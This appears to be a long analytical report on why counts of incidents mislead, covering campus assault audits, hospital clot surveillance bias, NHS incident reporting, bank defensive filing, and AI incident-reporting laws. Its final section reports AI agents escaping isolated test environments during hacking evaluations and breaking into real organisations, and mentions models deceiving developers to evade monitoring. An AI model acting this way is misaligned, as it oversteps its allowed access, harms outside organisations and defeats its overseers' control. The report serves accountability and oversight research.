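One objection is that an audit might encourage students to come forward, giving the college more assaults to count. Yung replied that few students would have known about the audits. According to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don't Tell the Full Story*, he checked a news database and found only 17 reports about such audits before 2009.

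The audits may also have come at unusual times, which is harder to rule out. Local complaints about how a university had handled sexual assaults or other violent crimes triggered most audits, and the Department chose only a few universities at random. If complaints tend to follow an unusually bad year, reports may be high around the audit and fall afterwards even if the university always counts correctly. The flat local police figures are evidence against this explanation, but not decisive, because students may tell the university about an assault without telling the police. Audits of randomly chosen universities would settle the question if there were enough of them.

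The size of the effect is also uncertain. Some of the 31 universities showed no spike. Pennsylvania State University's reported rate rose 14-fold during an investigation that followed revelations of child sexual abuse by a former football coach. In a simple average of percentage changes across the 31 universities, a rise that large would alone contribute 42 percentage points. The 44% figure is therefore convincing only to the extent that it holds without Penn State.

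The 44%, if we accept it, is how much reported assaults rise under audit, but it is easy to misread as the share that universities normally leave out. If a university reports 100 assaults in a normal year and 144 under audit, it normally leaves out 44 of 144, or 31%. The University of Kansas' *Professor: Universities underreporting sexual assault by as much as 44 percent* (2015) contains this mistake in its headline. "As much as" is also wrong. Auditors can't find assaults that students never reported, so the true number missing from the figures could be much higher.

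The English results make Yung's more persuasive. During audits, English police recorded a larger share of the crimes that victims reported to them, and the share fell in the years after the audits ended. American universities apparently did the same on a smaller scale. In both cases the improvement seems to have depended on continued checking, which is a reason to audit AI developers repeatedly and to be suspicious of a count that rises only in the year of an inspection.

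Yung recommended more frequent audits and higher fines. A bill before Congress at the time would have raised the maximum fine to $150,000 and created a public database of assaults reported in student surveys, so that applicants wouldn't have to rely on the colleges' own counts. Lawyers are still proposing changes to the Act, and Putrim (2026), in *Modernizing Campus Accountability*, looks to the state of Illinois for a model.

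### Why a victim survey would miss most AI misuse

Victim surveys work for burglary because people know when their home has been burgled. Most victims of AI misuse couldn't tell an interviewer that AI was involved. A man who loses his savings to a scam knows he has lost them, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. A hospital whose computers stop working after an attack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware. A survey could count both as victims of crime, but not as victims of AI misuse.

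In many other cases, no victim could report the misuse in a survey. If a chatbot refuses to help plan an attack and the user gives up, the request still counts as misuse, but nobody has been harmed. A child in an old abuse photograph is a victim, but she has no way of knowing that a stranger uploaded the picture to a chatbot last week.

Some victims do recognize AI misuse, such as a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her. She knows that the picture is fake and can probably guess how they made it. A survey of teenagers could estimate how often this happens, including cases that no developer detected. But it couldn't assign the cases to particular companies, because victims rarely know which app their classmates used.

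The developer, by contrast, can see what a user asked for but usually not what the user did next. English statisticians could compare police records with the survey because victims could say whether they had reported the same crimes to the police. A scam victim and an AI developer may each know half of the same case and be unable to match the halves. To estimate how much misuse goes undetected, researchers therefore have to sample what people do with AI systems rather than victims.

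## Hospitals that find more complications because they test more

A patient can develop a blood clot after surgery without feeling anything. These clots often form in the deep veins of the leg (deep vein thrombosis). If a piece breaks off and lodges in the lungs, it becomes a pulmonary embolism, which can kill. Hospitals can prevent many clots with blood thinners and compression devices, so American regulators use the rate of clots after surgery as a measure of hospital quality.

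Many blood clots go undetected unless somebody orders a scan. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and outcomes of critically ill patients*, a trial protocol, cites a study of injured patients who had weekly ultrasounds. Nobody had suspected 86% of the clots the scans found. A hospital that scanned only patients with suspicious symptoms would have found about one in seven of them.

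In 2011 Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost, two doctors at Johns Hopkins University, used this example in the medical journal JAMA to explain *surveillance bias*, which occurs when recorded cases differ because some people looked harder than others. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* quotes their summary, "the more you look, the more you find". Some doctors scan high-risk injured patients for clots even when they have no symptoms, while others think this is unnecessary or too expensive. Both approaches are defensible, but hospitals that scan these patients will report more clots.

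Haut and Pronovost also worried about how doctors would respond to tying money to the count. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, doesn't pay for the extra care when certain patients develop a clot in hospital. Clark (2011), in *Pronovost*, reports that they called this "a clear incentive to avoid diagnosing this event".

Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients. The first is good at prevention, so only 10 patients develop a clot, and it scans widely enough to find 9. The second has 20 patients with clots and finds only 5 of them. The published rates are 9 and 5 per 1,000, so a patient who compares them will choose the second hospital, which has twice as many clots and leaves 15 of them untreated.

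### A test on nearly a million patients

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. They combined public quality data on 2,838 American hospitals with Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals in 2009 and 2010. They divided the hospitals into four equal groups, once by how often each hospital scanned for clots and once by a quality score based on size, accreditations and participation in quality initiatives.

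| | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| **Grouped by scanning** | | |
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| **Grouped by quality score** | | |
| Patients given the recommended prevention | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Clots per 1,000 patients | 4.8 | 6.4 |

The clot rates, which are adjusted for differences in patients' risk, rose with each step up in scanning. The hospitals that scanned most recorded 2.7 times as many clots as those that scanned least. Hospitals with the highest quality scores gave slightly better preventive care but recorded a third more clots than those with the lowest scores.

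Dividing clots by scans gives about 16 clots per 100 scans in the group of hospitals that scanned least and 8 in the group that scanned most. If the second group had scanned more only because more of its patients had clots, and so more came in with swollen legs, each scan should have been about as likely to find a clot in both groups. The lower rate suggests that these hospitals were also scanning many patients whom other hospitals would not have scanned, though the calculation is rough because only the clot rates are adjusted for risk.

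The finding about quality is weaker. Large hospitals get higher quality scores and also take difficult cases, and adjusting for risk may not remove the whole difference. The gap in prevention was only 2.2 percentage points, too small to change clot rates much. Across all hospitals, better prevention went with slightly *more* recorded clots, but prevention explained only about 4% of the variation.

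The official prevention measures may also have been poor. Braun, Kolbusz and colleagues point out in *Venous thromboembolism performance measurement in the United States* that one measure checked whether patients received treatment between 24 hours before surgery and 24 hours after it, but ignored doses missed later. So a hospital could score well and still protect its patients badly in the following week.

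### A measure that outlived its critics

In *What do you do when evidence changes?*, Daniel Castillo of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, called the study "really strong" and "very good". The article also reported that the measure seemed to qualify for a special review, which few measures ever get.

Yet regulators kept counting clots. The best-known count is Patient Safety Indicator 12, which the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) maintains. Medicare includes it in a combined safety score for a programme to reduce harm in hospitals. Each year, the quarter of hospitals with the worst results in that programme lose 1% of their Medicare payments. Clots are only one part of the score, but a hospital near the cut-off could lose money because it scanned more.

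AHRQ did narrow the indicator. An older version, *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate*, included clots in the lower leg, while the 2017 version refers to proximal clots, which form higher up and are generally more dangerous. This should help if extra scans mainly find small clots. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*, a review, found that pattern in the lungs. Across 16 studies, the share of patients who had a CT scan explained 69% of the variation in how many had lung clots of any size. It explained 14% of the variation for clots outside the smallest branches of the lung arteries, which was not statistically significant. But with only 16 studies, the review could easily have missed a moderate effect.

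In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, went further in the direction Bilimoria and colleagues had warned about. Its final rule, summarised in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), adopts a new measure of clots after surgery and drops two measures of clot prevention, all starting with payments for 2030. At first, hospitals will lose money only if they fail to submit data. Later, their results will count towards the star ratings that patients see.

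The new measure draws on hospitals' electronic records, and CMS describes it as an adaptation of Indicator 12 that covers patients with any kind of insurance. According to Mathematica's *Hospital Harm* (2026), the measure counts a clot during the original stay only if the patient had a scan after surgery, followed by a diagnosis, a filter in a large vein, or a treatment dose of a blood thinner within 24 hours.

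Scans may also add false cases. One of the qualifying doses is 10 mg of apixaban a day, which many people take permanently for an irregular heartbeat. As the definition is written, a patient whose scan found nothing could count as having a clot if a doctor restarted this medicine the same day.

The measure does have one useful safeguard. It also counts clots diagnosed when a patient is admitted again within 30 days of surgery, so a hospital that didn't scan may still have to answer for clots it missed. But this works only if the patient comes back to a hospital whose data are included. Members of the expert panel that advised on the measure worried that surgeons might "game" it by sending patients elsewhere, according to Leflore, Anderson and Jacobs (2024), in *Summary of Technical Expert Panel Evaluation of Measures*. Even so, 15 of the 19 members who voted agreed that the measure could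 distinguish good care from poor care. (David Baker, a co-author of the 2013 study, was on the panel but missed the meeting.)

### Three ways to repair the count

One fix is to adjust for how often each hospital tests, but the new measure doesn't do this. Mathematica looked for risk factors outside a hospital's control, such as age, cancer and fractures, whereas hospitals control how many scans they do.

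Adjusting for scans would also create new mistakes. Poor prevention leads to more swollen legs and so more scans, which means the adjustment could excuse a hospital for clots it should have prevented. Dividing clots by scans would reverse the ranking in the 2013 study and make the hospitals that scan most look twice as good as those that scan least. A hospital could then improve its figure by scanning healthy people. An adjustment would work better if records separated scans of patients with symptoms from routine screening. Regulators who divide an AI developer's reports by the number of conversations it checked will have the same problem, because a developer that checks only suspicious accounts will have a high rate.

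Haut and Pronovost preferred to standardise the testing, with guidelines on which patients to scan, by what method and how often. If every hospital followed the same rule, differences in clot rates would mean much more. Lin, Hota and colleagues, in *Quality of traditional surveillance for public reporting of nosocomial bloodstream infection rates*, state the same condition for comparing hospital infections. But doctors disagree about whether screening people without symptoms helps them, and scans cost money. Hospitals in the lowest group would have needed five times as many scans to match the highest. Finding more small clots also means giving more people blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. A regulator that standardised testing to get a better statistic would have to justify the extra scans and treatment.

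The third repair is to count only cases that the hospital could have prevented. Haut and Pronovost suggested asking what share of patients with a clot had received a proper risk assessment and preventive treatment. In the invented example, suppose 1 of the first hospital's 9 known clots (11%) and 3 of the second's 5 (60%) occurred in patients who hadn't received this care. The second hospital now correctly looks worse.

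This seems the most promising of the three, as long as regulators use the share of cases that were preventable, not the number. The second hospital could reduce its 3 preventable cases to zero by never scanning, but scanning less would leave the share about the same if scans are equally likely to find both kinds of clot. But the share is unreliable when a hospital has only five known cases, and it depends on honest records. Braun and colleagues describe staff who add a reason for withholding treatment after the patient has gone home, so that the case passes. For AI misuse, a regulator could similarly look at the share of detected cases in which the model helped the user.

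### England's opposite reading

In England's National Health Service (NHS), staff report incidents that harmed a patient or could have done so, from a fall to a wrong dose that a nurse noticed in time. From 2003, hospitals sent these reports to a national database. The agency that ran it told them that organisations with more reports usually have a better safety culture. In 2016 the government published a league table of openness, based partly on incident reporting, and listed 32 NHS organisations as having a poor reporting culture.

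A clot rate is supposed to measure harm, while the number of near-miss reports depends on nurses choosing to report them. A hospital with many near-miss reports and few reports of serious harm could be one where people admit mistakes early.

Hutchinson, Young and colleagues tested this reading in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (2009). English hospitals with more reports scored better on safety culture questions in the NHS staff survey and had better risk management ratings. Slips, trips and falls also made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests their staff were reporting a wider range of problems. But the reporting rate had no apparent association with death rates.

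A larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), reached a similar result. It analysed 5.9 million reports, of which 70% described no harm and 0.9% described severe harm or death. Hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but reporting rates were not significantly associated with deaths or patient satisfaction. Staff reported more incidents where they said the hospital kept reports confidential and told them what came of incidents. The links between these survey answers and reporting were weak. The strongest correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in reporting.

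The staff survey supports the claim that openness leads to more reports, but it doesn't show that hospitals with many reports are safer, because some of its questions are about reporting itself. The lack of a link between reports and deaths doesn't settle whether those hospitals are safer. Most people who die in hospital die of their illness, so a real difference in safety might barely change the total number of deaths.

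Incident reports also miss most harm. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,006 admissions at one English hospital for *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (2007). They found 110 admissions in which an incident had harmed the patient, of which staff had reported six. If a hospital like this doubled its reports of harm, it would still miss about nine in ten cases.

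### Hiding among the diligent

Rewarding high counts gives hospitals a reason to file trivial reports. Suppose a dangerous hospital files 400 reports a year, 40 of them about serious harm. Its managers then tell staff to report every late meal and missing pillow, which adds 800 reports. The total triples, and the share about serious harm falls from 10% to 3.3%. The hospital now looks more open and safer, but its patients are in as much danger as before. If regulators praised AI developers for large numbers of bans, a developer could inflate its total in the same way by counting every spam account it closes.

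Even sincere reports don't make a hospital safe if nobody acts on them. Helene Donnelly, a nurse at Stafford Hospital, filed about 100 reports on its emergency department in the years before a public inquiry exposed appalling care there. It would have been a serious mistake to read her reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture.

A regulator can treat a low count as a warning without treating a high one as reassurance. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects England's hospitals, included possible under-reporting of incidents among the risk indicators it introduced in 2013. For hospitals with many reports, inspectors would still have to read a sample of the serious ones and find out what the hospital changed afterwards.

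## Banks that report too much to avoid fines

An NHS hospital might file trivial reports to look more open. Banks have a stronger motive to report too much, because regulators can fine them for missing a criminal's payment but not for reporting an innocent customer's payment.

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that may be money laundering, which means moving money to hide that it came from crime. In the United States, they file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Banks generally file one for any suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. In Britain, banks, lawyers and accountants have a similar duty to report what they know or suspect.

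American banks also file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious. Criminals split their deposits to stay under this limit. The economist Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) that the authorities left the word "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't plan around it too. But the vagueness also leaves banks unsure what to report. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file SARs, while the bank that wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering wasn't fined.

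### Takáts's model

Takáts built a model with one bank and one government. The bank can pay to monitor its customers' transfers and learn whether each one looks suspicious. It can then pay to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transfers. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

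Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and its monitoring classifies 90% of each kind correctly. (These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the model.) The bank finds 1,080 suspicious transfers, of which 90 are laundering and 990 are innocent. The other 8,920 look harmless, though 10 of them are laundering.

Should the bank report a transfer that looks harmless? Say a report costs $100 in staff time, and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. One in 892 harmless-looking transfers is laundering, so reporting them all is cheaper than risking the fine if

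fine × 1/892 × 1% > $100,

which means a fine above about $8.9 million.

The fine can also be too low to make monitoring worthwhile. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, the bank spends $100,000 on monitoring and $108,000 on reports of suspicious transfers. By reporting 90 laundering cases, it avoids fines for the 1% that the government would have uncovered, or 0.9 cases on average. Monitoring and reporting are therefore worth the cost only if the fine per case is at least $208,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $231,000.

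| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases the government prosecutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $26,000 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 9 |
| $231,000 to $8.9 million | Reports suspicious transfers | 1,080 | 67 |
| Over $8.9 million | Reports every transfer | 10,000 | 9 |

Between $26,000 and $231,000, the model has no stable outcome. If the bank monitors, the government mostly stops checking unreported transfers, so the bank has less to fear and stops monitoring. The government then checks more of them, and the bank starts monitoring again.

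The last column assumes that the government spends its effort where it is most useful. With 1,080 reports, it learns the truth about 74% of the reported transfers and 1% of the rest. With 10,000 reports, every transfer is reported, so the government can do no better than pick transfers at random, as it would with no reports at all. It then learns the truth about 9% of them. The total is about 892 transfers in both cases.

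Takáts calls excessive reporting "crying wolf". In the extreme case, a bank reports everything, but a real bank would lower its filing threshold gradually. Each doubtful report would make the others slightly less informative.

The argument depends on several conditions. The bank is never certain which transfers are criminal, and it has to spend money on monitoring before it knows anything. The bank is fined only for criminal transfers it fails to report. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows. A court can't later reconstruct how suspicious a transfer looked at the time, so it can't excuse a reasonable mistake.

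Those last two conditions hold less strongly for AI misuse. A developer can attach the conversation to its report so the police can judge for themselves how serious it is. If the developer also keeps the conversations it decided not to report, an auditor can check whether its reviewers' decisions were reasonable at the time.

### Lower fines and a price per report

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fine until the bank has a reason to monitor but no reason to report everything. Counterintuitively, he thinks the fine should be even lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates them harder and the bank is therefore more likely to be fined for what it doesn't report. If the government in the example uncovered 1.2% of unreported laundering instead of 1%, the upper limit on the fine would fall from $8.9 million to $7.4 million, and a bank facing a fine of $8 million would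 start to report everything.

Sometimes no fine can make a bank both monitor and report selectively. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $1. The bank then reports everything once the fine exceeds about $89,000, but it doesn't find monitoring worthwhile until the fine reaches about $112,000. Any fine large enough to make it monitor is therefore also large enough to make it report everything. Takáts expected technology to cause this problem, and cheap automatic filing also made Amazon's over-inclusive threshold practical.

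Takáts's second remedy is therefore to charge banks a fee for each report. A $100 fee would restore the gap between the two limits. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee is meant to make each bank consider how its report dilutes the other banks' reports. He also suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which banks that report well face no fines.

A fee on reports of child abuse material would be risky. The fee works in the model because a bank that doesn't monitor can still be fined for what it missed. American online companies have no duty to search for such material, so they could avoid the fee by not looking.

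In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that could partly reduce fines. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to "measure success by the volume of paperwork". Under the proposal, a bank with a properly established programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. But Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) points out that a FinCEN director described much the same policy in 2014, so banks may not change their habits. They also still risk large fines. In the 2025 fiscal year FinCEN fined TD Bank, a casino and a cash transport company a total of over $1.3 billion.

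### Evidence for crying wolf

Takáts compared American fines, reports and prosecutions from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002, FinCEN began fining companies for neglecting suspicious activity reports, and its yearly fines grew from $0.1 million to $35 million by 2004. Banks filed more reports each year, and the average yearly increase grew from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to about 45,000 in 2001–2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed roughly constant.

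This fits the model, but there are other possible explanations, and Takáts himself calls the evidence "scattered". The decline in prosecutions began before the Patriot Act of 2001 toughened the rules and before FinCEN imposed its own fines. After the attacks of September 2001, investigators may have had other priorities. Takáts also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so his figures would leave out a drug dealer convicted of a more serious crime with the help of a SAR.

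FinCEN's 2005 testimony is more direct evidence about the banks' motives. The agency worried that banks were "becoming increasingly convinced that the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny" was to file more reports, whether or not anything was suspicious. FinCEN called this "defensive filing". The broader term *defensive reporting* covers anyone who reports doubtful cases to avoid a penalty for missing a real one.

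More pressure doesn't always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how reporting changed at inspected Italian banks with how it changed at banks that weren't inspected. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure produces useful reports and only excessive pressure ruins them. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

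### How many reports investigators use

American filings are still growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million SARs for the year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. That is about 13,000 a day. (Even this total is uncertain. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also cites FinCEN, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year. Different start dates can hardly explain a gap of 700,000, so the two totals probably count different things.)

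Nobody knows what share of these reports investigators use. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful SARs are, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). The official figures cover parts of the question:

| Official figure | Result |
|---|---|
| SARs in 2025 that named subjects in five FBI investigation programmes | About 20,000, or 0.4% of all SARs |
| Investigations opened in 2025 by the US tax service's criminal investigators that began with a bank report of any kind | 11.7% |
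| Cases in which those investigators searched the reports | 94% |
| British SARs in 2024–25 that officials passed to counter-terrorism police | 1,101 of 866,616, or 0.1% |

The 0.4% figure leaves out every agency except the FBI, which lowers it as an estimate of the share of reports that are useful. But it may also include reports that named a suspect without helping the investigation, which would push the estimate up.

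The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the 11.7% as evidence that bank reports are becoming less valuable. But this is a share of investigations, not reports, so it could fall because the tax investigators found more leads elsewhere, even if the reports were as useful as before. Cato also compares it with a total of 28.7 million reports, three quarters of which are the automatic reports on large cash transactions.

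GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to access only 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. That share doesn't exactly measure use, because investigators can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or read a summary without opening the report. The figure also doesn't apply to SARs, which banks file only when something looks wrong.

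### Reports as a searchable database

Defenders of the system reply that most reports aren't meant to start an investigation. An investigator who already has a suspect can search the reports for that person's name and find bank accounts or business partners. The investigator doesn't have to read the millions of other reports, so excess reporting hinders this search much less than it would hinder someone checking every report for signs of crime.

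Investigators do use the reports this way. American agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches in the 2025 fiscal year. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, an estimated 47% searched the cash reports as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution, and 91% considered them important. About 90% of the 1,400 users who answered FinCEN's survey said the data helped them find new leads, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

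We can't tell from searches and opinions how many cases would have failed without the reports. The American tax investigators found at least one report about the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025. But banks file millions of reports a year, many about ordinary businesses that handle cash. To interpret the 88.6%, we would need to know what share of similar people who weren't under investigation also had a report.

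British data on recovered money are closer to a measure of results. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* found that SARs helped deny criminals £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, which was 36% of the total. That figure may include cases that police would have won without SARs. In GAO's survey, 64% of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with SARs but without the cash reports, which suggests that the two types of report partly duplicate each other.

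The evidence supports keeping a database, but not every report in it. According to GAO, doubling the $5,000 threshold would have cut banks' SARs by 21% in 2018. Law enforcement agencies worried about losing information, and they could test this by checking how many of the reports in that 21% ever helped a case. Each SAR also takes half an hour to three hours, according to a FinCEN estimate cited by Takáts. At that rate, last year's 4.8 million SARs took 2.4 to 14.4 million hours, and many of those reports put an innocent customer's name in a police database.

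Storing reports in a database is also not enough when somebody is in immediate danger, because a report about a user who is planning a shooting has to reach a person who reads it in time. Britain's National Crime Agency therefore picks out the most sensitive SARs for investigation and makes most of the rest available to police. OpenAI's 200 police referrals in a quarter are few enough for somebody to read them all, but developers could refer many more cases if they came to fear punishment for every one they missed. Reports like Amazon's are useless even in a database because they contain nothing to search for.

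### Opposite pressures on the same count

Penalizing an organization for missing a case inflates its count. The count shrinks if having cases leads to lawsuits, bad headlines or lost customers, because the easiest way to have few known cases is not to search. Both pressures can affect the same total.

Britain's figures may be an example. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* attribute 83.7% of the 866,616 reports in 2024–25 to banking and 0.39% to the legal sector. Paley, in *SAR struck*, calls the overall volume "unwieldily high" and some sectors "glaringly underrepresented". Banks handle far more transactions than lawyers, so we should expect a large gap, but we can't tell from the percentages alone how large it should be. If Paley is right, the national total reflects both over-reporting and under-reporting.

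The same can happen within one company. Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 real cases of misuse. It fears bad publicity, so it doesn't monitor one of its products and misses 600 of the cases. It also fears fines, so it files 600 doubtful reports from the products it does monitor. Its published total of 1,000 matches the number of real cases, but only 400 of the reports are correct. A regulator who read a random sample of the reports would discover that most were doubtful, but wouldn't learn about the 600 cases the developer missed.

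## AI incident laws and what disclosure has cost developers

AI developers, like banks, can now face fines for failing to report certain incidents. California and the European Union can already impose them, and New York will be able to from 1 January 2027. But these laws cover far fewer events than banking law does, and they usually require a developer to report only incidents it knows about.

### What the laws require

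California's law, known by its bill number SB 53, applies to companies that develop frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
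- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

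Misuse by users therefore counts only in extreme cases. The definition excludes fraud, fake nude pictures and a shooting planned with a chatbot. A developer could ban 11.4 million accounts in six months, as Anthropic did, and have nothing to report to California.

In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An encyclopaedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists four kinds of incident for New York that are much the same as California's.

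The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Because indirect harm counts, a shooting planned with a chatbot could qualify. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines and details. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

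| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Much the same four | Serious harm; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Does user misuse count? | Only if it is catastrophic | Only if it is catastrophic | Yes, if it leads to serious harm |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
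| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals | Yearly reports from a new state office | No regular figures |
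| Must the developer monitor? | No general duty, but large developers must publish a plan for identifying incidents and follow it | No general duty, but developers need a safety plan | Yes, though the developer largely decides how |

Some of the New York terms come from accounts of the version Hochul first signed in December 2025. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the 72-hour deadline as running from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, and eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives the penalties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final law keeps the 72-hour deadline.

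New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but it may not produce faster reports. A developer that takes two months to decide whether a strange event was an incident could still report on time, because the clock would start only once it decided. In both states, the clock never starts for an incident the developer doesn't notice.

California asks developers to report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. New York asks for the same four things, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Neither list includes how the developer found the incident or how much of its models' activity it monitors, so the reports don't help readers judge how hard the developer looked. New York's financial regulator, which will run the state's system,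 has broad power to write rules and could perhaps require developers to report both.

### A careful and a careless developer under these laws

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year that meet California's definition. At each developer, one incident injures somebody and is in the news the same day, while the other nine leave traces only in the developer's logs. The careful developer searches its logs and finds eight of those nine, on average 90 days after they happened, while the careless developer doesn't search.

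| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 10 |
| Learned of from the news | 1 | 1 |
| Found by searching | 8 | 0 |
| Reports to the state | 9 | 1 |
| Share of known incidents reported | 100% | 100% |
| Average time from incident to discovery | 80 days | Less than a day |

The careful developer appears to have nine times as many incidents as the careless one and to notice them much more slowly. It is also more likely to break the law by reporting late. If one report in ten misses the deadline, the careful developer can expect 0.9 late reports a year and the careless one 0.1.

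California's yearly figures will be anonymous, so readers would see only the total of ten reports. This spares the careful developer a bad ranking, but researchers can't adjust for effort because they can't tell which developer filed which report. If the careless developer started searching the following year, the total would rise from ten to about eighteen.

Requiring developers to publish a plan for identifying incidents could help a little, because California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own plan. But a careless developer could write a plan that relies on complaints and press reports, and would comply by following it.

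In Europe, the careless developer would be breaking the rules, since it has to keep track of incidents and the code expects it to look for them. But the AI Office might not notice, because a single report filed on time would give it little reason to suspect that nine others were missing.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) did things nobody had authorised. These were failures of the agents, not misuse by users, so they don't belong in a count of misuse. But they are the best evidence so far of what happens to an AI developer that publishes its own problems.

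The best-known incident came to light because the victim noticed it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported a break-in. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said its unreleased models had broken in during a test of their hacking skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

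Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own tests and found three more incidents. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. According to Government Technology's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs, and neither it nor the affected organisations had detected the intrusions at the time. The public would probably never have heard of them without the review.

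Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, so a less thorough search could easily have missed them. If another developer had the same rate of incidents and reviewed 10,000 runs at random, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 1/47,000)^10,000 ≈ 81%.

That developer could truthfully say it had reviewed thousands of runs and found no problem.

OpenAI also found most of its other published cases by looking back. On 16 September it introduced a voluntary system for disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model does something its developer didn't intend or authorise. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports, and by 16 October the company had published 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four most recently published cases all happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

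Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. The problem may have peaked then and faded since, because OpenAI now keeps its models off the live internet during training and testing. But if cases often take two or three months to surface, many from August and September wouldn't have been on the list by mid-October. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all test runs and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so the number of published cases could rise even if its agents behave better.

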